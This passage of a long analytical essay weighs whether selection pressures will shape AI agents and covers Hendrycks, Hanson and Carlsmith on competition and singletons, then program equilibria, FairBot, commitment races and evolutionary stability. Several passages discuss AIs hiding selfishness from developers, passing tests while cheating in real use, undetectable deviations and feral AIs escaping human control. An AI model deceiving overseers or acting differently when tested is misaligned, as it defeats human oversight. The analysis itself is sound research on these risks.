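Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich wrote *The Selfish Machine* largely in reply to Hendrycks. They point out that Lewontin's conditions don't specify who or what does the selecting. Dogs vary, puppies resemble their parents, and some dogs leave more puppies than others, so dog breeding meets all three conditions. But breeders have often killed dogs that bit people or kept them from reproducing, and many breeds became meek and obedient. Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of starting with this broad definition of natural selection and then drawing conclusions that hold only when selection is blind.

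Boudry and Friederich borrow from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith the idea that a process can be more or less Darwinian. AI development seems less Darwinian than the evolution of animals in several ways. Companies borrow ideas from unrelated products, engineers sometimes redesign a system from scratch, and above all, people with some understanding of the consequences choose which systems to copy. They consider present AI systems domesticated by the usual test for animals, which is whether humans control their reproduction. That doesn't make the systems safe, since people have bred dogs to fight, and an army could select AIs for lethality.

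Boudry and Friederich use the history of aviation to argue that market competition need not make human control meaningless. Airlines competed fiercely while flying became much safer, because passengers avoided dangerous airlines and governments regulated them. The 1988 Lockerbie bombing exposed Pan Am's poor security and contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Boudry and Friederich concede that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft, because it has so many uses and its makers don't fully understand how it works. But they point out that breeders worked for centuries without understanding genetics. Breeders had accidents, such as potatoes that turned out to be poisonous, but the process as a whole still went the way they wanted.

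A harder problem is that a selfish AI might work out what its breeders want and hide its selfishness. Boudry and Friederich reply that such an AI must already be selfish, so deception can't explain how selfishness arose. For the process to be Darwinian, selfishness would have to build up over many generations without the developers noticing and acting against it. Boudry and Friederich know of no convincing reason to expect that.

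This reply seems too quick, because the first systems need only vary slightly in how selfish they are and how well they hide it for selection to return. If developers remove every system they catch misbehaving, the remaining systems will include some that behave well and some that hide their misbehavior, and developers will copy both. Hendrycks notes that human societies have punished aggression and deceit for thousands of generations without getting rid of them, because people restrain themselves when they expect to be caught. Whether deceivers would become more common depends on how good the tests are and whether hidden selfishness brings any advantage between tests.

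Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that feral AIs, meaning ones that reproduce without human supervision and compete for money and computing power, could be very hard to remove. In Quillette, Boudry points out that after centuries of effort, people have eradicated only one human infectious disease, smallpox.

### When the breeders are AIs

An AI population could escape human control without evolving blindly. Boudry and Friederich think AIs that understood their situation might plan their evolution by explicit criteria. They ask why superintelligent AIs would put up with a "bumbling process of blind and unguided evolution".

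Boudry and Friederich also see a long trend away from blind selection. Birth rates and infant deaths have fallen in many countries, and people control the breeding of their livestock. Legal systems and languages, which once developed without a plan, now have official codes and deliberate reforms. If intelligence has been replacing natural selection, greater intelligence might replace it more completely. Humans or AIs might end the cycle of excess births and early deaths among wild animals. They call these ideas tentative and speculative.

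AIs that each planned their own succession could still be subject to selection among themselves, even though probably none would choose to submit to blind evolution. Suppose a hundred lineages start with equal resources, choose every successor with care, and make no copying errors. Ninety-nine choose successors that spend some of their income on things worth having, and these lineages grow 3% a year. One chooses successors purely for growth and grows 4% a year. After ln 99 / ln(1.04/1.03) ≈ 476 years, that lineage owns half of everything.

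A breeder who controls every kennel can keep all the dogs gentle, but a hundred breeders who live on prize money from dog fights can't, even if they all understand heredity. Boudry and Friederich's argument therefore supports the hope of suspending selection if one body, or an agreement among all the breeders, decides which AIs may reproduce, but Hanson's argument still applies if each lineage decides for itself.

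People could also lose out under a well-run breeding programme. Human breeders wanted dogs that were gentle toward humans. AI breeders might likewise select for honesty and restraint toward other AIs, and have no reason to select for the same behaviour toward people.

### Aliens and rot

Hanson sees no way to escape selection except to stop evolution, or to slow the changes that allow selection to act almost to a stop. He thinks this would require a strong government over the whole civilization. Such a government would be difficult to create, and he has two further objections.

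The first is that the arrangement would last only until the civilization met others that had kept competing. Hanson expects this to happen in roughly a billion years. Most people would consider a billion years of success enough, but restraint could also leave the civilization with less when it meets the others. If it expands in all directions at half its possible speed, it will have settled only an eighth of the volume it could have.

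When an audience member raised the same problem, Carlsmith agreed that a restrained civilization would either lose to fully grown power-seekers or end up in a wasteful arms race with them. But he suspects life is so rare that there may be no aliens within reach. Unless that guess is badly wrong, aliens are a weak reason to abandon restraint now, though they might be a reason not to expand too slowly.

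Hanson's second objection is that a static civilization in a changing universe may rot, keeping its old values while its abilities decline, at least compared with what they could have been. He has argued that competition at the largest scale is the only robust remedy for rot found so far. A decaying firm loses its customers to a better one, and a decaying country may copy its neighbours or be conquered by them, but a world government would have no neighbours. Its rulers might also forbid people to settle distant places that would be hard to control.

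Bostrom answers that a singleton can be minimal and allow experiment. It could let cities, firms and cultures compete freely, and let the failures disappear, as long as none copied itself without limit. Such a world could contain more variety than the present one.

A minimal singleton would deal with decay in the parts it governs better than with decay in its own enforcing body. If that body becomes corrupt or incompetent, something has to replace it, but any group strong enough to do so threatens its supremacy. Elections partly solve this problem within countries by replacing the rulers but keeping the rules. Hanson could reply that voters' values can decay too.

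Experimentation also makes enforcement harder. Any new kind of mind or society might grow faster than the rest, so a singleton that permits more experiments has more to watch. Carlsmith raises the related difficulty that selection acts on many things at once, including firms, ideas and habits within a single mind. It isn't clear which of these processes a government would have to stop, or what stopping all of them would mean.

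### Cultural drift, and another use for foresight

Hanson's recent writing suggests that the rot may already have begun. He uses "cultural drift" to mean changes in a society's values and norms that no longer help it adapt. In the past, cultures that adopted harmful norms tended to lose out to others, but that correction is weaker with fewer separate cultures. A forum post, *Trying to understand Hanson’s Cultural Drift argument*, adds the worry that the collapse of a global culture would do damage almost everywhere. In October 2026 Hanson warned that civilizations may keep rising and falling indefinitely unless people find ways to drive adaptation other than mass death and fragmentation. The podcast The Trajectory describes him as expecting the present world order to collapse and be replaced by a more adaptive one.

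If he is right, weakened selection is already doing harm. That would support his warning about rot, though nobody designed the present situation or set up institutions to make up for the missing competition. Some of his readers are unconvinced. He fears that low fertility will leave groups such as the Amish dominant within two centuries, but one reader doubts this because a lot can happen in that time and the groups themselves may change.

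Hanson no longer seems content to leave the matter to blind selection. His 2026 post *The End of Culture* proposes replacing accidental cultural change with deliberate steering. People would have to learn to manage cultures, build more competent governments, and come to value adaptation. For example, markets could forecast how well groups will adapt in the long run, and their leaders could earn more when the forecast rises and lose their jobs when it falls. Since most people don't care about adaptive success, Hanson suggests that they might instead pursue a goal that a collapse would delay, such as having a million people living in space.

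Hanson and Bostrom both want foresight to replace accident, but they would use institutions for nearly opposite purposes. Bostrom would protect values that competition might destroy, while Hanson would bring values closer to what competition would have rewarded.

Hanson has some hope that AI will end cultural drift. He attributes the drift of recent centuries mainly to capitalism, which changed the parts of life it ran too fast for the other parts to keep up. Capitalism already runs most of the AI world, so he thinks the problem might end soon after AIs replace people throughout the economy. In another post, *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?*, he names two attitudes that could prevent this. People might love AIs so much that they shield them from the market, as they shield humans, or fear them so much that they pass laws to align them with human culture. Many safety researchers regard such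 alignment as the main protection against disaster, but Hanson thinks it would keep AI cultures from adapting.

A reader of that post objected that the most adaptive thing for AIs to do might be to cut humans out entirely. The reader also complained that Hanson's word "adaptive" has several meanings. A culture can be good at spreading or at helping its members have children, while an AI can be good at making money for its owner. Capitalist societies have low birth rates, so something can be adaptive in one sense and not in another. This is a strong objection if the aim is to rescue human civilization, though it matters less to someone who, like Hanson, counts artificial minds among our descendants.

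### How bleak a competitive future would be

Hanson can accept continued competition partly because he thinks its results so far have been good. Animals have had brains for at least half a billion years, and he judges that their lives have on average been worth living, as have the roughly hundred billion human lives so far. He also expects values to change and doesn't mind modest changes. For example, he wouldn't consider it a terrible future if our descendants communicated mostly by text and lost interest in music.

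But losing music is a much smaller change than the one Hanson predicted in 2021. Descendants who wanted only to reproduce might also drop love, curiosity and justice, or keep them only while they are useful. Past minds are weak evidence about this future, since they enjoyed many things besides reproduction. Hanson's two positions are consistent only if such descendants would still have good lives, whatever their ultimate goal.

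Carlsmith takes seriously the possibility that a world of locust-like agents would be worthless or full of suffering, but he also looks for things other than consciousness that could survive in it. Pleasure might come with getting what one wants, though he is less sure of this. Some people hope that beauty comes with efficient design, as it seems to in a gazelle, but Carlsmith doesn't find missiles especially beautiful. He doubts these hopes because when competition pushes hard for only one of two different things, they are likely to stop occurring together, even if they have gone together in the past.

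One member of Carlsmith's audience thought he was too gloomy, because markets are competitive and reward people for providing what others want. Carlsmith answered that markets serve whoever can pay, and that an AI that wanted staples could trade very efficiently with one that wanted paperclips in a world where nobody was conscious. He compares the question to how people feel about wild nature, which some love and others find horrifying. He thinks the chance of a really bad outcome is high enough that nobody should simply let competition run.

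### Weighing control against competition

Carlsmith also fears the alternative. To hold back locust-like agents, a government might have to ban their creation and restrict space settlement, reproduction, economic growth, new technology and military power. He compares this to the Greek myth of Cronus, who ate his children because a prophecy warned that one of them would overthrow him. People who call for central control tend to picture a version they would like, but they may get a totalitarian state, or an incompetent one that shuts out anything new, as guilds and monopolies often do.

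Some of these controls might be necessary anyway. A civilization may want to stop sadists from creating minds to torture, or to keep anyone from getting a technology that could destroy everything. If it already polices for those reasons, watching for locusts too may add fairly little work. Carlsmith concludes that the best futures probably require a good deal of constraint on competition, at least from locust-like agents, despite the dangers, though he isn't sure such constraint is possible.

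Another of Carlsmith's readers estimated about an 80% chance that defence will be easier than attack in space, and so concluded that letting locusts do as they like would lose only about a fifth of the future's expected value. Carlsmith said in the talk that people keep telling him they are confident about this, and that their confidence surprises him.

To see how much depends on the number, let a good future be worth 1 and a locust world be worth v, and let d be the chance that defence wins. Unrestrained competition is then worth

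d + (1 − d) × v

With d = 0.8 and v = 0.2, competition is worth 0.84. Suppose central control leads to a good future with probability p and otherwise to a stagnant one worth nothing. Control is better only if p is above 0.84. If failure instead means a tyranny as bad as a good future is good, p must be above 0.92. But if defence has only a 0.3 chance of winning, competition is worth 0.44, and the thresholds fall to 0.44 and 0.72.

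These figures cover only full control and no control. A minimal singleton would have fewer powers to abuse, so its failures might be less harmful, but it might also let more locusts through. A civilization could also delay the choice until it knew more about warfare in space, as long as it stopped anyone from starting an irreversible race in the meantime. Carlsmith's reader was optimistic about defence but still wanted serious precautions wherever the answer was uncertain.

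## Whether AI agents can make promises that bind

Stopping an irreversible race requires either a ruler or an agreement that its parties cannot break at will. Bostrom accepted that advanced agents might bind themselves permanently by controlling their own motivations, and Shulman designed a treaty around tested inspectors. Goedecke doubted that clever agents would keep a promise once breaking it benefited them. Part of this disagreement has an exact answer, because game theorists have proved many results about programs that can read one another's code. The rest depends on how closely real AI agents resemble those programs.

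### Why rational parties fail to agree

In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon asked why rational states ever fight, given that war destroys things both sides want. Suppose two blocs of agents dispute 100 units of resources. Each bloc would lose 10 units by fighting, and the stronger bloc would have a 60% chance of winning everything. War is then worth 60 − 10 = 50 units to the stronger bloc and 40 − 10 = 30 to the weaker one. Any division that gives the stronger bloc between 50 and 70 units is better for both than fighting. Fearon gave two main reasons why they might still fail to agree on a division.

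One reason is private information. If the stronger bloc has a secret weapon that raises its chance of winning to 90%, war is worth 80 units to it, and it will refuse an offer of 60. It can announce the weapon, but a bloc without one would make the same announcement to get a better offer, so the weaker bloc has no reason to believe it. A demonstration would be more convincing, but it might help the weaker bloc build a defence.

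The other reason is that the parties cannot bind themselves to keep a deal. Suppose nobody has any secrets, but the stronger bloc is growing so fast that in a year its chance of winning will be 95%. It offers to take 60 units now and never ask for more. Next year, war would be worth 85 units to it, so it could demand at least that much and leave the weaker bloc with 15 or less. Fighting today is worth 30 units to the weaker bloc, so the weaker bloc fights, although both would gain if it could trust the promise. Agents that multiply at different rates would face this problem constantly, because growth keeps changing each side's chance of winning.

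Assadi counts both problems among the obstacles that future technology might reduce. Software agents seem better able than people to solve the commitment problem. People cannot show one another what they will do next year, but a program's behaviour follows from its code and its inputs, and others can read the code. Reading code helps less with the problem of private information. It might reveal the worst offer an agent would accept, which gives the agent a reason to keep its code secret, and it would not reveal how many weapons the agent has hidden. In AXRP's *49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), a podcast interview, Oesterheld, a computer scientist who studies such agreements, says that trading programs already compete on stock markets, but their owners keep the code secret because one trader's gain is usually another's loss.

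### Programs that read each other

The standard test of commitment is the prisoner's dilemma. Each of two players either cooperates or "defects" (refuses to cooperate). If both cooperate, each gets 3 units, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, it gets 4 and the other gets nothing. A player always gets one unit more by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect, just as both settlers hurried. Cooperating could stand for an agent limiting its own copies or continuing to spend on things worth having.

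The settlers benefited from cooperating because they met repeatedly, but repeated meetings don't work against an agent that could disarm everyone else by cheating once. A solution to the one-round game would therefore be much more valuable to a coalition than to the settlers.

In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz analysed a version in which each player submits a program that reads the other program's source code and then chooses for the player. He called a set of programs a program equilibrium if no player could do better by submitting a different one. The simplest cooperative example is a program that cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of itself and otherwise defects. If both players submit it, each gets 3. If only one does, it defects and the other player gets at most 1.

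R. Preston McAfee and J. V. Howard had found essentially the same program in the 1980s. One extra space in the code is enough to make two otherwise identical programs defect against each other. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) compares a population of such programs to an all-out war between incompatible cliques. A list of acceptable variants helps a little, but somebody has to write it in advance.

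The need for an exact match matters less if the parties can talk first, because they can agree on a text and both submit it, roughly as states do when they sign a treaty. An exact match is very unlikely if different developers write the agents years apart, or if the agents meet as strangers.

### How two FairBots come to cooperate

Barasz and colleagues proposed FairBot, a program that responds to what the other program does, regardless of how that program is written. FairBot searches for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and defects otherwise. If its proof system proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so it can't be exploited.

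The outcome is much less obvious when two FairBots meet. Each will cooperate if it can prove that the other will, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent. The answer comes from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. A formal system of arithmetic cannot prove in general that everything it proves is true. Löb showed that whenever the system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" for a particular statement S, it can also prove S. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an overview for mathematicians, notes that when S is a contradiction, the theorem becomes Kurt Gödel's result that a consistent system cannot prove its own consistency.

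Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first. The proof that both are true, which Barasz and colleagues credit to Vladimir Slepnev, goes as follows:

1. The second FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof of A. So if A is provable, B is true. In the same way, if B is provable, A is true.
2. Anyone who can prove "A and B" can prove each of them separately.
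3. Therefore, if "A and B" is provable, "A and B" is true. This conclusion follows from the two programs' code, so the formal system can prove it too.
4. That is exactly the condition in Löb's theorem, so the system can prove "A and B".
5. Each FairBot finds a proof that the other will cooperate, and both cooperate.

Neither program runs the other, so they don't get stuck in a loop. Each looks for a finite piece of text, and the theorem guarantees that the text exists. The two FairBots can be written in different programming languages and even use somewhat different systems of logic.

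A real program has to stop searching for a proof at some point. Andrew Critch addressed this in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) by proving a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. Both FairBots defect if the limit is too short for any proof, but they cooperate once it is long enough. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues have since checked this result by computer in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026).

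Duclaux and colleagues also worked out what happens when FairBot meets its mirror image, a program that cooperates unless it can prove that the other will defect. Swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" throughout any proof gives another valid proof of the same length, so the two programs must make opposite choices. No program can exploit FairBot, so FairBot defects and gets 4, while the trusting program cooperates and gets 0. Two of the trusting programs defect against each other. An agent that cooperates by default therefore does badly here, even against its own kind. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, thinks of FairBot as setting up a self-fulfilling prophecy, so it matters that the prophecy is a good one.

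FairBot also cooperates with programs that always cooperate, even though it could get 4 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to avoid this. It cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it and would defect against a program that always defects. Defecting against unconditional cooperators could protect a population under selection. If they did as well as everyone else, they might become common, and a program that always defected could then exploit them.

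### Simulating instead of proving

A program that relies on proofs may be of little use against a large neural network, because it may be impossible to prove anything about what the network will do. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) recommends running the other program instead. But if each program simply simulates the other, the simulations never end and neither program reaches a decision.

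Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, found a simple remedy. With a small probability ε, his program cooperates without looking at its opponent. Otherwise it simulates how the opponent's program would play against it and copies that move. When two such programs meet, each simulation in the chain has a chance ε of being the last, so the chain almost certainly ends. The last program cooperates and all the others copy it, so both players cooperate. If ε is 0.05, the chain contains 19 simulations on average. Oesterheld compares his program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that begins by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move.

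Now suppose one player submits a program that always defects. With probability ε it meets the unconditional cooperation and gets 4. The rest of the time the other program sees it defect, copies it, and leaves it with 1. On average it gets

4ε + 1 × (1 − ε) = 1 + 3ε.

A program that always defects gets 1 + 3ε on average, which is less than the 3 it would have got by cooperating as long as ε < 2/3. With ε = 0.05, it gets 1.15. Defecting occasionally doesn't help either, because a program that cooperates with probability q gets 1 + 3ε + q(2 − 3ε) on average, which rises with q whenever ε < 2/3.

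These programs can also cooperate with the ones that rely on proofs. In *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, Oesterheld (2022) showed that his program and FairBot cooperate with each other. PrudentBot also cooperates with his program if PrudentBot is allowed a small chance of cooperating with a program that always defects. The program that accepts only exact copies cooperates with none of them. This is encouraging because agents from different developers would not need to use the same method, as long as each used one of the flexible ones.

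Simulation has a serious drawback for powerful agents, however, because each party must give the other a complete working copy of itself, which the other could search for weaknesses or put to work. The copy must also be unable to tell that it is in a simulation, or the agent could behave well in the simulation and badly outside it.

### Knowing which code is running

All these results assume that each program sees the code the other will really use. An agent might show others an honest program and replace it afterwards, or keep a second agent that nobody knows about. Inspection teams such as Shulman's could look for hidden agents, but they would never see everything.

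Duclaux and colleagues analyzed games between two programs that see only part of each other. They say a player has undetectable deviations if it can always switch to a program that behaves differently but looks the same to its opponent. If both players can do this, the only stable outcomes in which each submits a single program are those of the ordinary game, which in the prisoner's dilemma means mutual defection. Knowing a lot about the other program doesn't help if none of that knowledge is about what the program will do this time. For example, an agent that can distinguish a test from a real negotiation can pass every test and still cheat in the negotiation.

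They also tested eight programs with partial information about their opponents. Each program cooperated only if it was confident enough that its opponent was one it would cooperate with if it knew which program it was facing. When the programs required 80% confidence and information about behaviour removed 47% of the uncertainty about which program the opponent was, mutual defection was the only stable outcome. At 48%, full cooperation became stable. When the programs required 50% confidence, removing 14% of the uncertainty was enough. When they required certainty, cooperation needed complete transparency.

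They then let selection act on the programs, so that a program became more common when it earned more than average. Harris uses the same kind of rule for self-designing AIs. Every simulated population ended up cooperating fully above the threshold, and none did below it. These figures depend on an assumption about how long certain proofs have to be. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still leads to full cooperation, but there is no single threshold.

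This fits the earlier result that restraint spreads among agents who can see each other's preferences. However, the model has only eight programs, which meet at random in pairs and cannot fake the information others receive about them. We can therefore learn little about real agents from its exact thresholds. More generally, cooperation may work without perfect transparency, but only if cheating leaves some trace.

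A large neural network might meet this requirement even if its own workings remain unreadable. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between powerful AIs, suggests that an AI could hand a decision to a subagent, a smaller program that must follow instructions others can audit. In a treaty on copying, for instance, the subagent might control access to the chips that copies would run on. The other parties would then need to understand only the subagent, though they would also have to guard the hardware it runs on and make sure that the AI had no other chips.

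### From two parties to many

A coalition hoping to suspend selection would have many members. The definition of program equilibrium extends easily to many players, as in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), which had language models play such games. But a program equilibrium protects only against one player changing its program at a time. A treaty among many agents would also need to withstand groups of players who cheat together. Barasz and colleagues mention that Tennenholtz and Dov Monderer studied agreements of this kind.

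Tennenholtz's exact-copy method works for any number of players, but the flexible methods are harder to extend beyond two. Suppose each of three programs simulates both of the others, except for a small chance ε of stopping. Each simulation then starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average, which is more than one if ε is below one half, so the process may never end. Simulating only one player, chosen at random, keeps the simulations from multiplying, but a program that sees the second player defect then cannot tell whether that player is cheating or punishing the third.

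Cooper and colleagues solve both problems by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers. The sequence determines how deep the simulations go, so they always stop, and the programs can reconstruct who defected first. The programs can then sustain any outcome that gives each player more than the others could limit it to. They also need to store the results of earlier simulations, because otherwise the expected running time is infinite.

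Some agreements fail without shared random numbers. In an example from Cooper and colleagues, three pirates have 30 gold pieces, and each gets 10 if they all cooperate. If any pirates defect, up to two of them get 14 each and everyone else gets nothing. Two pirates can prevent this by both hiring a lawyer, which gives everyone 9, but a defector can't be stopped if only one pirate hires a lawyer.

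Suppose the first pirate's program defects three times in four. The other two each detect this in their own simulations about three times in four, but not always at the same time, so often only one of them hires the lawyer. The first pirate averages 10.75 pieces, more than the 10 he would get by cooperating. If the others punish him by defecting instead of hiring the lawyer, he still averages about 10.66. With shared random numbers, they would nearly always catch him together and leave him with 9.

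Agents in contact with each other could probably arrange a shared source of random numbers, though some agreements wouldn't need one. Cooper and colleagues proved that independent random numbers are enough when each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from each player's action. That condition might fit a treaty under which each member pays into a common defence fund. It fits a race for unclaimed stars less well, because what an agent gains by hurrying depends on who else hurries.

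### Choosing the terms

A method that can make almost any agreement stable does not determine which agreement the parties will adopt. In the AXRP interview, Oesterheld gives an example where one player always cooperates and the other cooperates only 60% of the time. With the payoffs above, the second player gets 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 4 = 3.4 and the first gets 0.6 × 3 = 1.8. This is still an equilibrium, because the second player's program will always defect if the first player submits any other program, which would leave the first player with 1. In a coalition that restrained copying, a similar threat could give one member a much larger quota than another.

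The parties might look for a principle of fairness, but different principles can lead to different divisions. Suppose two AIs can divide 100 units, neither gets anything without a deal, and the second has no use for more than 50. The Nash bargaining solution maximises the product of their gains and gives each of them 50. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each the same fraction of the most it could gain, or about 66.7 units for the first AI and 33.3 for the second. If each AI insists on the principle that favours it, they demand about 116.7 units between them.

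### The rush to commit first

An agent that can bind itself may try to do so before anyone else does. *The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) illustrates this with the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel forces the other to swerve. If both throw theirs away at the same moment, they crash.

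Kokotajlo argues that any agent which chooses purely by expected consequences is vulnerable to this tactic and has a reason to use it, because it will give in to threats it believes and make threats if it expects others to give in. Such agents would do better as a group if they all learned more before committing, but each gains by committing early. A commitment counts as early if an agent makes it before learning of the other's commitment and the other learns of it before deciding, even if it was not made first.

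In his example, two AIs want only to protect themselves. After thinking briefly about game theory, each rewrites itself to punish anyone who bullies it. One counts any demand above the Nash solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution as its threshold. When they meet years later, neither can back down, and they go to war.

Kokotajlo argues that even a very intelligent agent may not foresee this problem in time, because the pressure to commit acts on agents while they are still immature, and they may bind themselves before they are wise enough to do it well. He also considers the objection that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people, and replies that people have trouble making lifelong commitments, whereas an AI could simply alter its code. He mentions a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and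 asks what would have happened if she had been able to commit herself to it.

He is not certain that the problem is large, and nobody seems to have a complete solution. The 2025 post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* originally proposed that an agent can avoid outside pressure by not simulating others until it has made its own commitment. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw. He still had a more modest hope of stopping a small overlap between two demands from escalating into disaster.

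In the AXRP interview, Oesterheld describes how an agent facing a biased offer could remain partly cooperative and punish just enough to make the bias unprofitable. Suppose the first AI demands 66.7 units and the second thinks 50 would be fair. The second could accept 74% of the time and otherwise walk away. The first would then average 0.74 × 66.7 ≈ 49 units, slightly less than if it had asked for 50.

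This works if the second AI commits to a graded response before the first commits to its demand, or if the first can still lower its demand. It also requires that a failed negotiation do limited damage, because a 26% chance of failure is a terrible risk when the alternative to a deal is a war that destroys both sides.

The results about FairBot, which promises only to do what the other program does, still hold, but commitment races show that agents who can make binding promises can also make binding ultimatums. A coalition would therefore be safer if its members agreed on the terms before binding themselves.

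### Merging goals instead of exchanging promises

Agents that merge don't need lasting promises, because no separate agents remain to betray one another. Dai argues that AIs could merge easily by jointly building a successor whose goals both sides can check as they build it. The handover still requires some trust, because one AI could transfer its resources and the other could then keep its own. Transferring them in small steps reduces this risk. If two AIs with 100 units each take turns handing over one unit, the most that either can lose by going first is one unit. This wouldn't work for something that can't be divided, such as control of a single decisive weapon.

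Two agents would also still have to bargain over how much weight each one's goals get in a merger. If both committed in advance to refuse any weight below 60%, they would not merge.

AIs may not have explicit goals to combine, which is a bigger problem for merging than for simulation-based agreements. Oesterheld's program only needs to run its opponent and check what it does, while a merger has to preserve what each party wants in situations that neither has yet met.

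Dai has a more general argument that doesn't depend on explicit goals. Designers, or evolution, will eventually explore a far larger range of minds than biology did. Some of those minds will coordinate much better than people do, and Dai expects competition to favour them because coordination is such an advantage. A critic replied that in nature, selection often favours creatures that benefit from cooperation without contributing. Dai answered that the argument concerns cooperation that some mechanism makes mutual, and FairBot at least proves that such mechanisms can exist.

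The critic accepted that cooperation would probably become easier but expected this to happen gradually, as a continuation of human trends. The timing matters for natural selection because copying a program is already easy, while proving what a large neural network will do is hard. If agents can copy themselves long before they can make binding promises, the period before any treaty, which worried Shulman most, will be long.

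## Whether defectors and newcomers can be contained

A binding promise restrains only the agents that make it, and even they may find a way to cheat. Cheaters, or new agents that never accepted the agreement, could start as a tiny minority and multiply at the coalition's expense. Biologists have studied the same danger since the 1970s by asking when a rare variant can spread through a population that behaves differently.

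### When a rare variant can invade

A population can resist rare variants if it plays an evolutionarily stable strategy. The biologist John Maynard Smith introduced the idea in 1972, and a paper he wrote with George Price the next year made it widely known, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* recounts. Let V(B, A) be what strategy B earns on average against strategy A. Then A is evolutionarily stable if one of two conditions holds for every other strategy B:

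- V(A, A) > V(B, A). Rare B-players nearly always meet A-players, and they do worse in those meetings than A-players do.
- V(A, A) = V(B, A) and V(A, B) > V(B, B). The two do equally well against A, but B falls behind once B-players begin to meet one another.

If both comparisons come out equal, B is neutral. Selection neither favours nor removes it, and its numbers drift up and down by chance.

In the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, players earn 3 units each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 4 and the other player earns 0. If each round has a 3/4 chance of leading to another, a pair plays four rounds on average. Two players of tit for tat, the copying strategy mentioned earlier, then earn 12 units each on average. A player that always defects gets 4 from tit for tat in the first round and 1 in each later round, for an average total of 7,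 so it cannot invade a population that plays tit for tat.

Tit for tat is still not evolutionarily stable. Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987), in *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game*, argued that no strategy is if it fixes one move for every possible history. Selection acts only on the responses that players actually use. Suppose a few "suspicious" players appear, which defect once and then play tit for tat. A tit-for-tat player and a suspicious player take turns exploiting each other, and the tit-for-tat player earns about 6.9 units. A more forgiving variant, which retaliates only after two defections in a row, settles into cooperation with the suspicious player and earns 9. It does as well as tit for tat against everyone else, so it becomes more common whenever suspicious players are present.

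### Harmless variants that let defectors in

That forgiving variant does no damage by itself, but harmless variants can make it possible for harmful ones to spread. García and van Veelen (2018) explain how in *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*. A player that always cooperates earns 12 units in a population of tit for tat, the same as everyone else, so such players can become common by chance. A defector earns 16 units against a player that always cooperates and 7 against tit for tat. If a share x of the population always cooperates, a rare defector averages 7 + 9x, which is more than 12 once x passes five ninths. Defectors can then spread, though they could not have invaded a population made up only of tit for tat.

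Cooperation can return by a similar route. In a population of defectors, the suspicious version of tit for tat always defects, so selection neither favors nor opposes it. If its share drifts above about 26%, a strategy that cooperates for two rounds and then copies its partner can invade.

García and van Veelen simulated populations whose strategies could grow to any length, and found endless cycles between cooperation and defection. With more than 500 players, over 80% of the transitions came through harmless variants, and with 1,000 players all of them did. They concluded that smarter strategies would not end the cycles, because the theory covers every strategy a computer could carry out. How new variants arise matters more than how smart the strategies are.

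Their theory leaves out mistakes in carrying out a strategy, which can help make a strategy stable. Boyd (1989), in *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game*, pointed out that if players sometimes make mistakes, every sequence of moves occurs occasionally, so every response is tested. A strategy can then be evolutionarily stable if it is the best reply to itself after every possible sequence. With the payoffs above and rare mistakes, the cooperative strategy "win-stay, lose-shift" meets this condition. It repeats its last move after earning 3 or 4 units and switches after earning 0 or 1. An agent that defects against it gains 1 unit, but both players then defect for a round, and the agent loses an expected 1.5 units. Always defecting also meets the condition, so mistakes can stabilize a ruinous custom too.

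### Players who can see the invasion coming

These models assume that variants arise at random and that agents react only after payoffs arrive. Foresighted agents could break both assumptions. A coalition could stage a fake defection to see which members fail to respond, so unconditional cooperators would no longer spread unnoticed by drift. It could also change the payoffs by expelling or fining members. Agents that choose their own successors would also control the supply of new variants, which may matter more than how clever the strategies are.

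A mutant enters a population whenever it happens to arise, but a calculating defector can wait until vigilance has lapsed or until it has allies. Huttegger and Zollman (2010), in *The Limits of ESS Methodology*, note that evolutionary stability tests a population against only one kind of disturbance, mutation. An invasion by a large bloc is a different test. In the example above, unconditional defectors who arrive all at once beat tit for tat only if they make up more than five sixths of the combined population. That threshold is reassuringly high, but a bloc with a better strategy might need a far smaller share.

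Nobody can list every strategy such a bloc might use. García and Traulsen (2025), in *Picking strategies in games of cooperation*, consider it fairly easy to stabilise cooperation when one knows every possible invader. They doubt that designers of artificial agents will know every invader, because their agents will meet others with different internal designs and companies are unlikely to reveal fully how their products work.

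Hidden signals are one unexpected strategy that can help cooperation. Robson (1990), in *Efficiency in evolutionary games*, studied games with several stable outcomes, some better than others. Suppose two agents that follow an old protocol earn 2 units each, two that follow a new one earn 3 each, and a mismatched pair earns nothing. A lone user of the new protocol earns nothing and fails. But a variant that can send a signal without losing any units can use the new protocol with anyone who shows the signal and the old one with everyone else. It earns 3 from its own kind and 2 from the rest, so it spreads.

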